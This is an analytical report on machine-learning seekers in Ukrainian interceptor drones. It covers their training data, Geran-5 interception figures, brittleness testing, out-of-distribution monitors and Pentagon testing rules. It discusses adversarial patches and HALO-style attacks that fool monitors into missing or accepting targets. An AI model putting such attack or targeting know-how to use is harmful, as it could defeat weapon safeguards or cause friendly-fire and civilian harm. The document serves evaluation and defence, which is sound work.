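In 2023 pictures showed Russian aircraft parked with tyres on their wings, which puzzled observers. The following year Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty" recognising such an aircraft as a plane, according to RFE/RL. Moore was in a position to know how some models had behaved, but she gave no figures and named no models. Difficulty in a test also doesn't show that the tyres caused any weapon to miss.

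### What the interceptors learned from

Developers of interceptor drones can collect a great deal of footage of their targets, the Shahed-type drones, because these come in large numbers and for years kept nearly the same triangular shape. The problem is that nearly all of this footage shows one family of aircraft.

Varenikova reports in the New York Times that, according to Brave1, dozens of companies train on the more than 10,000 interception videos behind SkyFall's system. She adds that SkyFall also flies replicas but could not possibly fly enough of them to train the system fully. Later accounts present this last point as an admission by SkyFall. The trade site DroneXL, for instance, writes that the company "admits" it. Varenikova makes the claim in her own words and doesn't quote SkyFall, though the company may well have told her so. The claim is plausible either way, since a day of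 replica flights yields footage of one object over one forest in one day's weather.

SkyFall gives a fuller list of its training material in Militarnyi's *P1-SUN Long*, a report from the Eurosatory arms fair in Paris. The company says it uses data from its interceptors' combat use, simulations, and its own device that imitates the heat signature of Shahed-type drones. That device only adds examples of Shaheds. Simulations could in principle show other airframes, but SkyFall does not say whether its own do. The company can also update the network remotely, without taking the drones back from their crews.

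The number of videos is a poor measure of the range of aircraft in them. In the calculation with eight airframes, extra footage of familiar shapes hardly reduced the uncertainty about the next airframe. SkyFall has not published how many of its videos show jet-powered versions, or the cheap Gerbera and Parody drones that Russia sends along with the Shaheds. Interception videos also exist only for drones that somebody found and an interceptor reached. They leave out drones that no interceptor got near because of cloud, height or a shortage of crews, so a network trained on them sees few drones in those conditions. Other footage may make up for this, but that is not clear from the public accounts.

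SkyFall says that its interceptors made dozens of AI-assisted strikes between November 2025 and the middle of 2026, among thousands of interceptions overall. The company, which sells the interceptors, does not give the number of attempts, so the success rate of the AI-assisted strikes cannot be calculated.

The Ukrainian state has tried to widen access to footage through the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment in which approved companies train and test models on military data. According to the defence ministry's announcement, *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, its partners are the Ministry of Digital Transformation, the armed forces, a military intelligence research institute and the American company Palantir, whose software the platform runs on. The Dataroom's first focus is detecting and intercepting enemy drones. At launch it held labelled and organised sets of ordinary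 and thermal images of aerial targets, including Shahed types, from material that service members had collected. The ministry promised to expand the sets gradually. Ukrainian defence developers get access after a security check.

More than 100 companies had access to the Brave1 Dataroom when Ukraine's Ministry of Defence published *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The statement describes data on various types of aerial target, recorded in different weather, at different times of day and with different sensors. A separate programme, Avengers Labs, lets Ukrainian and foreign companies train models on millions of labelled frames from combat sorties.

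The laboratory evidence supports training on this kind of variety. In the thermal-camera tests by Lenhard and colleagues, the choice of training data mattered far more than the choice of network. It is unclear whether the Dataroom has enough variety, because the ministry does not publish how many types of aircraft the sets contain, how many images it has of each, or how many images show friendly and civilian aircraft that a seeker should not attack. The ministry states that real data "significantly improves" the accuracy of recognition but gives no figure. It makes these statements while recruiting companies and advertising a national programme, so a general claim of improvement is weak evidence.

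If a hundred companies train their products on the same shared footage and an aircraft is missing from it, all of those products may fail on that aircraft unless the companies have other sources. Separately trained products might have failed on different things. However, one addition to the shared collection can reach every company at once.

### The Geran-5 and its interception figures

Geran is the Russian name for the Shahed drone family. The Geran-1 and Geran-2 have piston engines and triangular delta wings, and the jet-powered Geran-3 and Geran-4 have a similar shape. The Geran-5 has a tubular body and straight wings and looks more like a small cruise missile, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's interceptor tech outpaced by Russia's jet-powered Geran-5 drones* and an agency article in the Hindustan Times. It is among the war's clearest examples of an airframe that would be wholly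 new to a detector trained on delta-wing drones.

Reports differ on when the Geran-5 was first used. The Hindustan Times article dates its first use to August 2026, while The Insider describes Russian Telegram channels showing it in use against oil and gas sites in Ukraine's Sumy region in April. In November an interceptor brought down a version called the K5-K, which Ukrainian military intelligence classes as a small winged missile, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian SPYS Intercepted Geran-5 K5-K, Which Reaches Speeds of Over 450 km/h* (2026). Nobody outside the programmes knows when developers first had enough footage to train on, or therefore how long the shape stayed unfamiliar.

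Reports on the Geran-5 often say that about 60 per cent are shot down, against about 95 per cent of older drones. Ukrainian officials have published several such figures, which do not all cover the same drones. Colonel Yurii Ihnat, the air force spokesman, gave the 60 per cent figure in a September interview with the Financial Times, relayed by the Hindustan Times. Two weeks later, President Zelensky gave a figure for jet-powered drones in general. In October, the General Staff published one for the Geran-4, reported by Murdoch (2026) in *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones*. The General Staff's totals for October and for a week in late November are in UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* and *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

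| Official source | Date or period | Drones covered | Share stopped | Figure for other drones | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ihnat | 14 September | Geran-5 | About 60% | 95% for "other variants" | Hindustan Times |
| Zelensky | 28 September | All jet-powered | 57% | None given | Kyiv Independent |
| General Staff | Three months to late October | Geran-4 | Nearly 60%, up to 80% in some attacks | None given | Murdoch |
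| General Staff | October | All jet-powered | 66% | 89% for conventional Shahed types | UA.News |
| General Staff | 22–28 November | All jet-powered | 77% | 91% for conventional Shaheds, Gerbera and Parody | UA.News |

Only Ihnat's figure is for the Geran-5 alone. His 95 per cent for "other variants" probably excludes the Geran-4, because the General Staff put that drone at nearly 60 per cent over a period that includes the date of his interview. Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* gives a matching peak rate of around 95 per cent for piston-engined drones. The familiar pair of numbers therefore compares the newest jet with the oldest propeller drones, which differ from it in nearly every respect.

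In the November figures, the General Staff counts 871 of 1,126 jet-powered drones as destroyed. It counts other types, which include decoys, as stopped if the defenders either shot them down or suppressed them, including by electronic jamming. These differences in counting may explain part of the remaining gap between jets and other types. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* that defenders did not shoot down 255 jets that week and did not stop roughly 70 other drones.

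All the counts come from the Ukrainian armed forces and government, which have reasons to report both high and low figures. Zelensky called 57 per cent "much less than necessary" when Ukraine was short of missiles and asking partners for more. The General Staff, which reports a rising trend, has an interest in keeping up morale. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, and a government that wanted only to reassure people would not have published a figure as low as 57 per cent.

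### Speed, altitude and shape

A low interception rate could mean that seekers fail to recognise the Geran-5. To see why the figures can't establish this, it helps to split an interception into three steps, each of which has to succeed. Some defender must find the drone and get within reach of it, then recognise and lock on to it, then destroy it:

interception rate = reach × recognise × destroy

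As an invented example, suppose the three values for an old drone are 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99, which multiply to 0.95. If a new drone is faster and the first value drops to 0.62, the product falls to 0.60. The product is also 0.60 if the new drone is just as easy to reach but looks unfamiliar, and the second value drops to 0.62 instead. Both cases give the same published rate, as could smaller drops in both values.

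The officials and engineers who have explained the fall attribute it to the first step. The Geran-2 flies at up to about 185 kilometres an hour, the Geran-4 at up to 500 and the Geran-5 at up to 600, according to the Kyiv Independent. The Hindustan Times article also reports a maximum altitude of around 6,000 metres, higher than that of earlier drones, and resistance to jamming. A senior engineer at a defence contractor told the Kyiv Independent anonymously that the Geran-5 is 150 kilometres an hour faster than the Geran-4, so interceptors should meet it from the front instead of chasing it, which the engineer called "a much harder problem to solve".

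SkyFall also described the Geran-5 in terms of speed. In *Ukraine's Skyfall unveils details on JetKiller interceptor UAV*, Rozouvan asked the company about an interceptor it had designed for the Geran-3 and Geran-4. The spokesperson answered that if the Geran-5 "reaches a similar speed, then sure it can hit it as well". The answer did not mention shape, but this is only weak evidence that recognition is not a problem, since a company showing a product at Farnborough is unlikely to volunteer one. Better evidence is that Quantum Systems, SkyFall and the Ukrainian security service have all been building faster interceptors, which would be an odd priority if existing interceptors were arriving in time but failing to recognize the target.

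Speed also hurts defences that don't use learned recognition. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports that faster drones can cut the time mobile gun teams have to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds. People aim those guns, and they can recognise a tube with wings as a threat without training images.

The Geran-4 is the closest thing to a control because it has a jet engine but keeps the delta shape that every Ukrainian developer has footage of. The General Staff put its interception rate at nearly 60 per cent, the same as Ihnat's figure for the tubular Geran-5. *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* (Altman, 2026) attributes the Geran-4's success against low-cost interceptors to its speed and altitude. The similar interception rates for the two drones suggest that shape did not cause most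 of the fall from 95 per cent.

This comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods, and defences changed quickly in between. The labels may also be imprecise. h.ua's *Україна збиває майже 60% реактивних «Гераней» за останні три місяці* (2026) gives the Geran-4 figure under a headline about jet-powered Gerans in general. If crews can't always tell a Geran-4 from a Geran-5 on radar, each count will include some of the other type. The Geran-5 is also faster, so it should have done better than the Geran-4 even without its new shape. The published rates show no such difference, but they may be too coarse to show one of this size.

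Learned seekers were also probably involved in too few interceptions to explain most of the fall in the national rate. That rate covers fighter aircraft, missiles, guns, jamming and interceptor drones, and most of those drones have human pilots. In June SkyFall reported "dozens" of AI-assisted strikes among "thousands" of interceptions. If dozens means fewer than 100 and thousands means at least 2,000, the share is below 5 per cent. If that share held for the whole country, the national rate would have fallen by about 5 points even if every learned seeker had failed on every Geran-5 and no pilot had stepped in. The actual fall was about 35 points. Other companies may rely on recognition more than SkyFall does, and the share has probably grown since June, but it would have had to grow a great deal to account for the difference.

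None of this shows that learned seekers recognise the Geran-5 well. They may do badly on it with little effect on the national figures. Speed alone could also cause recognition failures. If an interceptor flies at 300 kilometres an hour and its camera can make out a drone at 500 metres, it has almost 16 seconds before contact when chasing a Geran-2 at full speed, because it closes at only 115 kilometres an hour. Head-on against a drone flying at 600, it has 2 seconds. The detector then gets an eighth as many frames to confirm a lock, and it sees the drone from the front, an angle that may be rare in footage of chases. An engineer who found more missed locks on the Geran-5 would still have to work out whether the new body, the shorter viewing time or the new angle was responsible.

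The rise in the rate for jet-powered drones since September, from 57 to 66 to 77 per cent, is open to the same doubts. Faster interceptors entered service over those weeks, and the air force was making what Ihnat called "very intensive use" of its fighters. Sven Kruck, co-chief executive of Quantum Systems, had told the Kyiv Independent around the start of October that Ukraine should be controlling the air better in four to eight weeks. The rate improved roughly on that schedule, but he sells interceptors, and the figures do not separate the effect of interceptors from that of fighters. Developers may also have retrained their networks on Geran-5 footage by then. Controlled tests are needed to show how much retraining can achieve, since the national rate would have risen in November with or without it.

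### Successes on video, failures in the files

The public sees interceptors mostly in footage of hits. Quantum Systems released video of one of its drones striking a Geran-5, and Zelensky shared video of the security service's interceptor doing the same. These videos prove that the interception is possible. The Kyiv Independent reports that two other models have confirmed kills against a small number of Geran-5s. None of these interceptors has a public count of launches, or of flights on which the seeker never found its target.

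Companies lose customers if they publish their misses, and armies that do so show the enemy which changes are worth making. Armies have particular reason to withhold recognition failures, because paint is easy to copy. The lack of published failures is therefore not evidence that they are either frequent or rare.

Lange (2026), who describes himself as one of the few people who test interceptors adversarially, wrote on Substack that most interceptor demonstrations bring down few or no target drones, even at the end of 2026. He blames sensors and control software that are hard to train and "tend to fool themselves or simply glitch". The post is a useful counterweight to manufacturers' videos, but it gives about as little supporting detail, with no named demonstrations and no counts. It also advertises his own series of articles on the subject, and it does not separate recognition failures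 from the other difficulties of hitting one small, fast object with another.

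## Testing for brittleness before and during use

A detector is brittle if it works well under the conditions its developers tried but fails under others that a person would consider nearly identical. Developers and buyers can't measure brittleness from the public record of the war, so they have to look for failures deliberately. They can split test scores by airframe, vary conditions in steps, ask a team to make the system fail, and fly it against real targets. Each method finds failures that the others miss.

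### Splitting the score by airframe

Suppose a test set has equal numbers of images of ten airframes. The detector finds nine of the airframes in 95 per cent of their images and the tenth in 30 per cent. Its average detection rate is

(9 × 95 + 30) / 10 = 88.5 per cent

A buyer who sees only this figure would probably think the detector was slightly worse than hoped on every airframe. Under the 4-in-5 confirmation rule from the toy example, with independent frames, an average detection rate of 88.5 per cent gives about a 0.90 chance of a lock in one run of five frames. The actual chance is 0.98 for each of the nine airframes and 0.03 for the tenth.

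Assuming equal numbers of images for each airframe is also optimistic, because footage of a new or rare aircraft is scarce. If the tenth airframe supplied only 1 per cent of the images, the average would be above 94 per cent and would barely reflect the failure.

Testers can report the detection rate for each airframe and look at the lowest, but the lowest of many rates is partly a matter of luck. With 50 independent images per airframe, a detector that finds each of ten airframes 95 per cent of the time will typically score about 90 per cent on its worst. A rate of 90 per cent on one airframe is therefore not a concern, but chance cannot plausibly explain a rate of 30 per cent. These rates also cover only the airframes in the test set. Estimating the rate for a new design requires the leave-one-airframe-out method.

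It is useful to split test results by more than airframe. The thermal detector that Lenhard and colleagues examined missed far more drones over urban areas than over water. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten airframes, six backgrounds and four distance bands make 240 combinations, which need 12,000 images at 50 each, and 50 frames from one flight contain much less information than 50 separate encounters. Testers can also split results only by conditions that someone recorded. If a detector fails on frosted wings and nobody recorded frost, those misses are spread thinly across all 240 combinations.

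False locks also need to be broken down by aircraft type, because a low overall rate could hide one type of light civilian aircraft that the detector falsely identifies as a target nearly every time.

### Changing the conditions in steps

Testers can also gradually vary one condition, such as light, range or the state of the aircraft's surface, and record the detection rate. Some detectors get worse slowly, while others stay near 95 per cent and then fall to 20 per cent after a small change. For the second kind, testers need to know how close the drop is to ordinary conditions.

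The test steps have to cover the whole range. In the thermal study, the miss rate fell as the drones grew larger in the image, then doubled for the largest ones. A tester who stopped before the largest size would have reported that the detector improves steadily as the weapon closes in. Coarse steps can also miss an effect. The adversarial patch from Hartnett and colleagues stopped working after shrinking by about a tenth, and a test that halved the patch size at each step could not have located that point.

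Editing existing pictures is the cheapest way to make the steps. Software can darken an image, blur it, add haze or shrink the target. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has supported open-source tools for this kind of test. However, edited pictures don't show how the camera itself responds. Darkening a finished picture would not have reproduced the failure in one recording of the thermal study, where the contrast changed abruptly.

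Changing one condition at a time also misses failures that occur only when two or more change together, such as a pale aircraft against bright cloud at long range. With six conditions at five levels each, one-at-a-time testing takes 25 measurements, while testing every combination takes 15,625. Testers can run that many on rendered images but not in the air, so they usually have to choose combinations by judgement.

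### A team that tries to cause failure

A red team tries to make the system fail, so its search resembles what an opponent would do more closely than a random sample does. If the team finds a paint scheme that the detector misses, testers know that the failure exists but not how often it would occur in ordinary encounters. If the team finds nothing in 500 attempts, testers can't use that result to set an upper limit on the miss rate, because the attempts were not a random sample.

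The value of a null result depends on the team's skill, time and access, as the computing fault in the decal study showed. A useful report would include whether the team had the network's weights or only a public stand-in, how long it worked, and how the network responded to a pattern of the same size that wasn't computed to fool it. Testing with full access approximates the worst case, and a successful attack should worry the developer less if it fails without that access.

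A red team has to try to cause false locks as well as hide targets. In a June 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised the possibility that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded American systems into causing friendly fire or civilian harm, because allies might then restrict American bases or overflight. He cited no such incident, but the possibility matters for test design because a team that only tries to hide targets would not look for this failure.

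DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has funded two programmes in this area. GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) produced public software for attacking and defending models, and a collection of photographs of printed adversarial patches. The later programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), aims to build a red team that can assess AI-enabled battlefield systems under operational conditions. Such assessments can include the camera, the tracking software and the operator, while most of the published evidence concerns research models and individual frames.

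### Live trials

A live trial tests the whole chain, from the sensor to the confirmation rule and the steering. But live trials are expensive, so few are run, and a small number of trials supports weaker claims than people tend to expect.

Suppose an interceptor locks on to its target in all 60 of 60 independent trials. The formula that Shrestha and colleagues applied to their 21 failed attempts with a decal also gives the highest miss rate compatible with this record:

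*p*(max) = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049

A system that hits its target in all 60 trials could still have a true miss rate as high as 4.9 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes 299 trials without a miss. A single miss in 60 trials raises it to nearly 8 per cent.

Trials are seldom independent. If the 60 trials were ten passes on each of six days, and each day's light and weather decided the outcome of all ten passes, the evidence would be closer to six trials, and the limit would be 39 per cent. The limit for each airframe is also 39 per cent if the team spreads 60 independent trials over ten airframes, because each airframe gets only six.

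The calculation also covers only the conditions that the team tried. Sixty locks on replicas of a Shahed over one test range set no limit on the failure rate against the Geran-5, or against a Shahed over a city. Even trials drawn at random from real encounters can miss a rare condition. If low sun behind the target defeats the detector and occurs in 2 per cent of encounters, 60 random trials have a 30 per cent chance of not including it.

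Combat provides many more trials, and Project Agincourt, Hegseth's initiative to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems, relies on them. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October 2026 letter in which the project's leaders wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems the department expands and which it cuts. That is a sensible check on manufacturers' staged demonstrations, but it has two gaps as a test for brittleness. Combat records cover only the targets a weapon has met, so they leave out any airframe the enemy has not yet used. They are also a fair test only if they include every launch, and the flights on which a seeker found nothing are the easiest to lose or to blame on the weather.

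A cheaper option is to run a new network on recorded or live video without letting it steer, and to compare its detections with what the pilot saw. This can yield thousands of encounters for the price of a few flights. However, it doesn't show how the network's own steering would change later frames, and, like the training footage, it includes only targets that pilots found.

### Monitors that flag the unfamiliar

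Testing before use can't cover everything a seeker will meet. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor is meant to catch some of the rest during use. It scores how unfamiliar each image looks and flags those that score above a threshold. The system can then hand the decision to a person or break off the attack.

Some monitors use the detector's own confidence, and treat a low top score as a sign of unfamiliarity. This fails in the way the forced labels did, since a network can be very confident about an object it has never seen. A refinement called the energy score keeps information that the confidence throws away. Raw scores of 10 and 2 for two classes give a confidence of 0.9997, and so do raw scores of 2 and −6, because only the difference counts. The energy score is

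energy = −log [sum of exp(*z*_j) over all classes *j*]

which is about −10 in the first case and −2 in the second. The higher value suggests that the image has weaker evidence for every class, as an unfamiliar object often does.

Other monitors measure distance. Before a network chooses a label, it turns the image into a list of numbers, its internal representation. The monitor stores these lists for the training images and measures how far a new image's list lies from the nearest stored one:

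*d*(*x*) = smallest value, over all training images *x*_i, of ‖*z*(*x*) − *z*(*x*_i)‖

The developer sets a threshold that a small share of familiar images, often 1 per cent, would exceed. This avoids forced confidence, but it depends on the representation separating new things from old ones, which no theorem guarantees in general.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, November 2025) tested a distance monitor on radar images. The researchers, from a US Navy warfare centre, the Air Force Research Laboratory's munitions directorate and a contractor, trained networks to tell ten types of vehicle apart using simulated images with heavy random noise added, and studied four of them closely. They set the monitor to flag about 1 per cent of images like those in training, then gave it clean simulated images, real radar images of the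 same vehicles, and real images of two of the vehicles from a steeper angle.

| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Flagged images classified correctly | Other images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1–2% | 69–83% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 92–98% | 83–100% |
| Real, similar angle | 16–32% | 52–78% | 76–92% |
| Real, steeper angle | 82–96% | 25–80% | 36–100% |

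The ranges cover the four networks. Without the noise, the monitor flagged up to nine tenths of the images, but the networks still classified more than 90 per cent of the flagged ones correctly. One network was more accurate on the flagged images than on the rest. An image can therefore be unfamiliar to a network without being hard for it to classify.

Rainey and colleagues conclude that flagging outliers is no substitute for measuring performance. The results on real images at a similar angle support a milder version of this. The flag carried some information, since the networks were wrong about 1.6 to 2.7 times as often on flagged images as on the others. But it was a poor safeguard, because 44 to 77 per cent of each network's mistakes were on unflagged images.

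The monitor flagged all 7,200 photographs of small objects and all 7,200 images of random noise, but a seeker's hard cases look much more like its targets than these do. The study tested only one type of network, on small images of ground vehicles. The steeper-angle set had only 114 images, so its last column is based on 5 to 21 images per network.

### When most flags are false

A monitor can have good error rates and still be wrong most of the time it raises a flag. Suppose that 2 per cent of encounters involve something unfamiliar, and that the monitor flags 95 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the familiar ones. In 1,000 encounters there are 20 unfamiliar objects, of which it flags 19, and 980 familiar ones, of which it flags 98. The share of flags that are right is

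19 / (19 + 98) = 0.16

Five out of six flags concern ordinary targets, so an operator who checks them may soon stop checking carefully. If the seeker breaks off the attack instead, a tenth of the ordinary attack drones escape it, which is a serious problem on a night with hundreds of them.

If the false-flag rate in the example fell to 1 per cent, about 66 per cent of flags would be correct. But such a rate can be hard to hold outside the laboratory. In the radar study, a monitor set to a rate of about 1 per cent flagged 16 to 32 per cent of real images of vehicles the networks knew. At a false-flag rate of 25 per cent, only 7 per cent of flags in the example would be correct.

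The calculation counts a flag as correct if the object is unfamiliar, but the people at risk care whether the detector is wrong. The radar study shows that an object's unfamiliarity and a detector error don't always occur together. Some of the 19 correct flags would be new attack drones that the detector had labelled correctly.

An opponent can also attack the monitor. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) describes how small computed changes to an image can make a familiar object look unfamiliar to the monitor, or an unfamiliar one look familiar. In a seeker, the first kind of attack could cause a missed lock, because the system would decline a real target. The second would remove the warning just when the detector was most likely to be wrong.

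Developers can train monitors to resist such attacks, but Lyons Keenan and colleagues note that earlier methods often resisted attacks in only one direction or became worse at separating ordinary images. Their own method beat the next best by an average of about 7 points under attack and 3 points without one, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation. They tested changes to the pixels of digital photographs, which are easier to control than paint on a moving aircraft, so the size of the threat to a seeker's monitor is uncertain.

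### Who requires such tests

The most detailed public rule is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires testers to show that a weapon works as expected in "realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A weapon that can't complete an engagement as its commander intended must break it off or ask the operator for further input. In a learned seeker, an out-of-distribution monitor would do this job.

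The wording plainly covers an enemy who repaints his aircraft. It probably also covers a new airframe, as part of a realistic environment, even if the enemy designed it for range rather than deception. But the directive doesn't specify how many airframes to test against, the maximum acceptable miss rate or the required confidence level. A programme could comply whether it tested against a single replica or twenty types of aircraft.

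The testing rule applies to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. Some systems also need approval from a group of senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement for urgent military need. A law summarised in AGORA, a database of AI rules, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days, with its reasons and expected duration. Outsiders can seldom see the reviews. A spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), and officials later declined to name the systems under review.

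The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. Searches of news coverage found no report that the department had met the 3 September deadline, so the 2023 text appears to be still in force. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This is more demanding than passing a test on held-back images, though the memorandum does not specify what level is enough. It also ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to submit standard testing methods within 120 days, but it allows for classification, so the methods may never become public.

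Gallego objected that a memorandum's 90-day deadline could shorten testing. The memorandum only partly supports this concern, because it calls for removing "unnecessary barriers" to deployment but also demands rigorous testing and validation. Its effect will depend on what the revised directive drops.

The defence act for 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses, according to LawAI, a legal research organisation. The framework could eventually cover seekers, but one written mainly for language models would have little to do with airframes.

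Under Project Agincourt, the office that leads technology development for unmanned systems also handles developmental testing, and a joint task force is responsible for operational testing, training and deployment, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Putting testers close to users should speed up the discovery of ordinary faults, but the organisations reporting the failures are also under pressure to field the weapons.

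The British Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024, covers AI systems throughout their life, including their testing. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party, but it reviews weapons under its own rules. A reviewer can't judge whether a learned seeker can tell a military aircraft from a civilian one without test results for both. Article 36 doesn't prescribe any tests, so the quality of the legal review depends on what the engineers measured.

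States have not agreed on a common test at the United Nations either. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One makes risk assessment part of the testing cycle but gives no method. The parties' expert group was to report to a review conference in November 2026.

### What should trigger a new test

According to the Congressional Research Service, Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to be tested again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. Retraining a seeker's network is the clearest case. SkyFall can update its interceptors remotely, so such a weapon could change from week to week.

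The radar study suggests that even a minor retraining deserves a new test. Rainey and colleagues trained 50 copies of the same network on the same images with the same settings, changing only the random starting weights. On new images like those in training, the copies' accuracy ranged from 88 to 97 per cent. On the steeper-angle images, it ranged from 11 to 96 per cent. A retrained network may therefore keep its usual score but lose, or gain, most of its ability to handle a new viewpoint.

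Repeating 60 flights after every update would be impractical. Rerunning a fixed library of recorded footage, split by airframe and condition, takes little effort, and the developer can repeat the flights only when an update changes those results or the camera is new. The library has to stay out of the training data, which is hard to stick to when it contains the only footage of a rare aircraft.

The rules cover changes to the target less well than changes to the weapon. A weapon whose software and hardware stay the same can suddenly become unreliable because the enemy has changed its aircraft, but the 2023 directive ties repeat testing to changes in the weapon. A commander or programme manager may well order new tests when a Geran-5 appears, though the retesting rule does not clearly require them.

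The Pentagon's recent guidance on counter-drone weapons also leaves unclear whether a new enemy airframe calls for another safety review. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 telling the services not to repeat a weapons safety review unless a material change creates new risk. The department's press release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, limits this to the "same system, configuration and use case". A new airframe does not change the system or its configuration, but readers could disagree about whether it is a new use case. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth has since issued a corrected copy, so the current wording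 may differ.

The memo also requires approval authorities to reuse test results from other services for commanders who face the same threat, and allows interim approvals where testing suggests low or manageable risk. It requires them to count delay as a risk too, which is fair when drones are already attacking a base. Reuse is harder to defend for a learned seeker than for a gun, because the seeker's miss rate against the same drone can be very different over water and over a city. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need, which is enough time to read a test report but hardly enough to commission a missing one.

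OOD monitors may be more useful for deciding when to retest than for judging single targets. In the earlier example, the monitor flags 11.7 per cent of all encounters. If a new airframe raises the unfamiliar share from 2 to 10 per cent, it flags 18.5 per cent. Over 200 encounters, that means about 37 flags instead of the usual 23, while chance typically moves the count by only four or five. Most flags would still be poor evidence about the object flagged, but the rise would be good evidence that something had changed. Fog or a new camera could cause the same rise, so someone has to look at the flagged images before ordering tests.

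Testing during use depends on someone collecting the problems that are flagged. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the ten were drawn from more than 300, so the sample is small. But the Pentagon's 2021 memo on responsible AI calls for real-time monitoring, and the division that helps train staff on those guidelines had filled three of its ten positions as of February.

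## Retraining and other remedies, and what each costs

When testers find that a detector misses an aircraft, the obvious remedy is to train it on pictures of that aircraft. Developers can also try to prepare the detector for aircraft they have no pictures of, or limit the harm when recognition fails. Most open research on these remedies uses cars, pedestrians or everyday photographs, so its results indicate what kinds of gains and drawbacks to expect, but not how large they would be for a particular seeker.

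### Adding images of the new appearance

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested how far training on added examples helps a network handle similar ones. They further trained the network ResNet-50 on photographs, half of which were overlaid with a semi-transparent pattern of coloured geometric shapes. Before this training, the network did badly even when the pattern was faint. Afterwards, it came close to human performance on a different arrangement of the shapes in the same colours.

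The retrained networks handled new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not colour schemes that were missing from their training. Two of the three had trained on two colour schemes, so a second scheme apparently did not teach them to ignore colour. If the same held for vehicles, training on pictures of trucks with black-and-white stripes would help a detector recognise trucks with wider or slanted stripes, but perhaps not red and yellow ones. The analogy is loose because these patterns covered the whole picture, while paint covers only the vehicle.

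In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) retrained three programs that find a printed patch in an image and blank it out before the image reaches the detector. They used a large, varied collection of patches for the retraining, then tested the programs on pictures of people wearing patches. The table shows the detectors' average precision for people, out of 100.

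| Patches in the test | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Five types included in the retraining | 52 to 84 | 71 to 86 |
| Two types left out of it | 4 to 52 | 22 to 73 |

The published average gain of 15 points combines a gain of about 10 points on the patch types included in training and 29 on the others, which had much more room to improve. Variety therefore helped with patches absent from training, but unevenly. On one of the new types, the gain ranged from 4 points for one program to 67 for another. This remedy does not help with a new airframe, which has no patch to blank out.

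Adding more general training images is a much weaker remedy. Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 models and found that the share of successful attacks fell by about 3 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images, and by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in model size. Larger models usually train on more images, and separating the two effects reduced the gain from images alone to about half a point. Increasing model size is more effective, but a seeker's small onboard computer limits how large the model can be.

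### Synthetic images

A team with little footage of an aircraft can render training images from a 3D model. The software records where the aircraft is in each image, so nobody has to label it. However, a detector trained on rendered images may not work with a real camera.

For *SimD3*, Pandat, Muvva and colleagues (2026) rendered 178,639 images containing drones, birds or both. They used 15 drone models, eight of them carrying loads such as boxes and bags, and placed them in virtual cities, countryside, fog and snow. They used some of these images to train a standard YOLOv5 detector and a modified version designed to focus on the informative parts of an image. The scores are mAP at an IoU of 0.5, from 0 to 1.

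| Training images | Test images | Standard | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Synthetic | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Synthetic and one real dataset | The same real dataset | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Synthetic and one real dataset | VisioDect, real and unseen | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Synthetic and one real dataset | LRDD, real and unseen | 0.23 | 0.38 |

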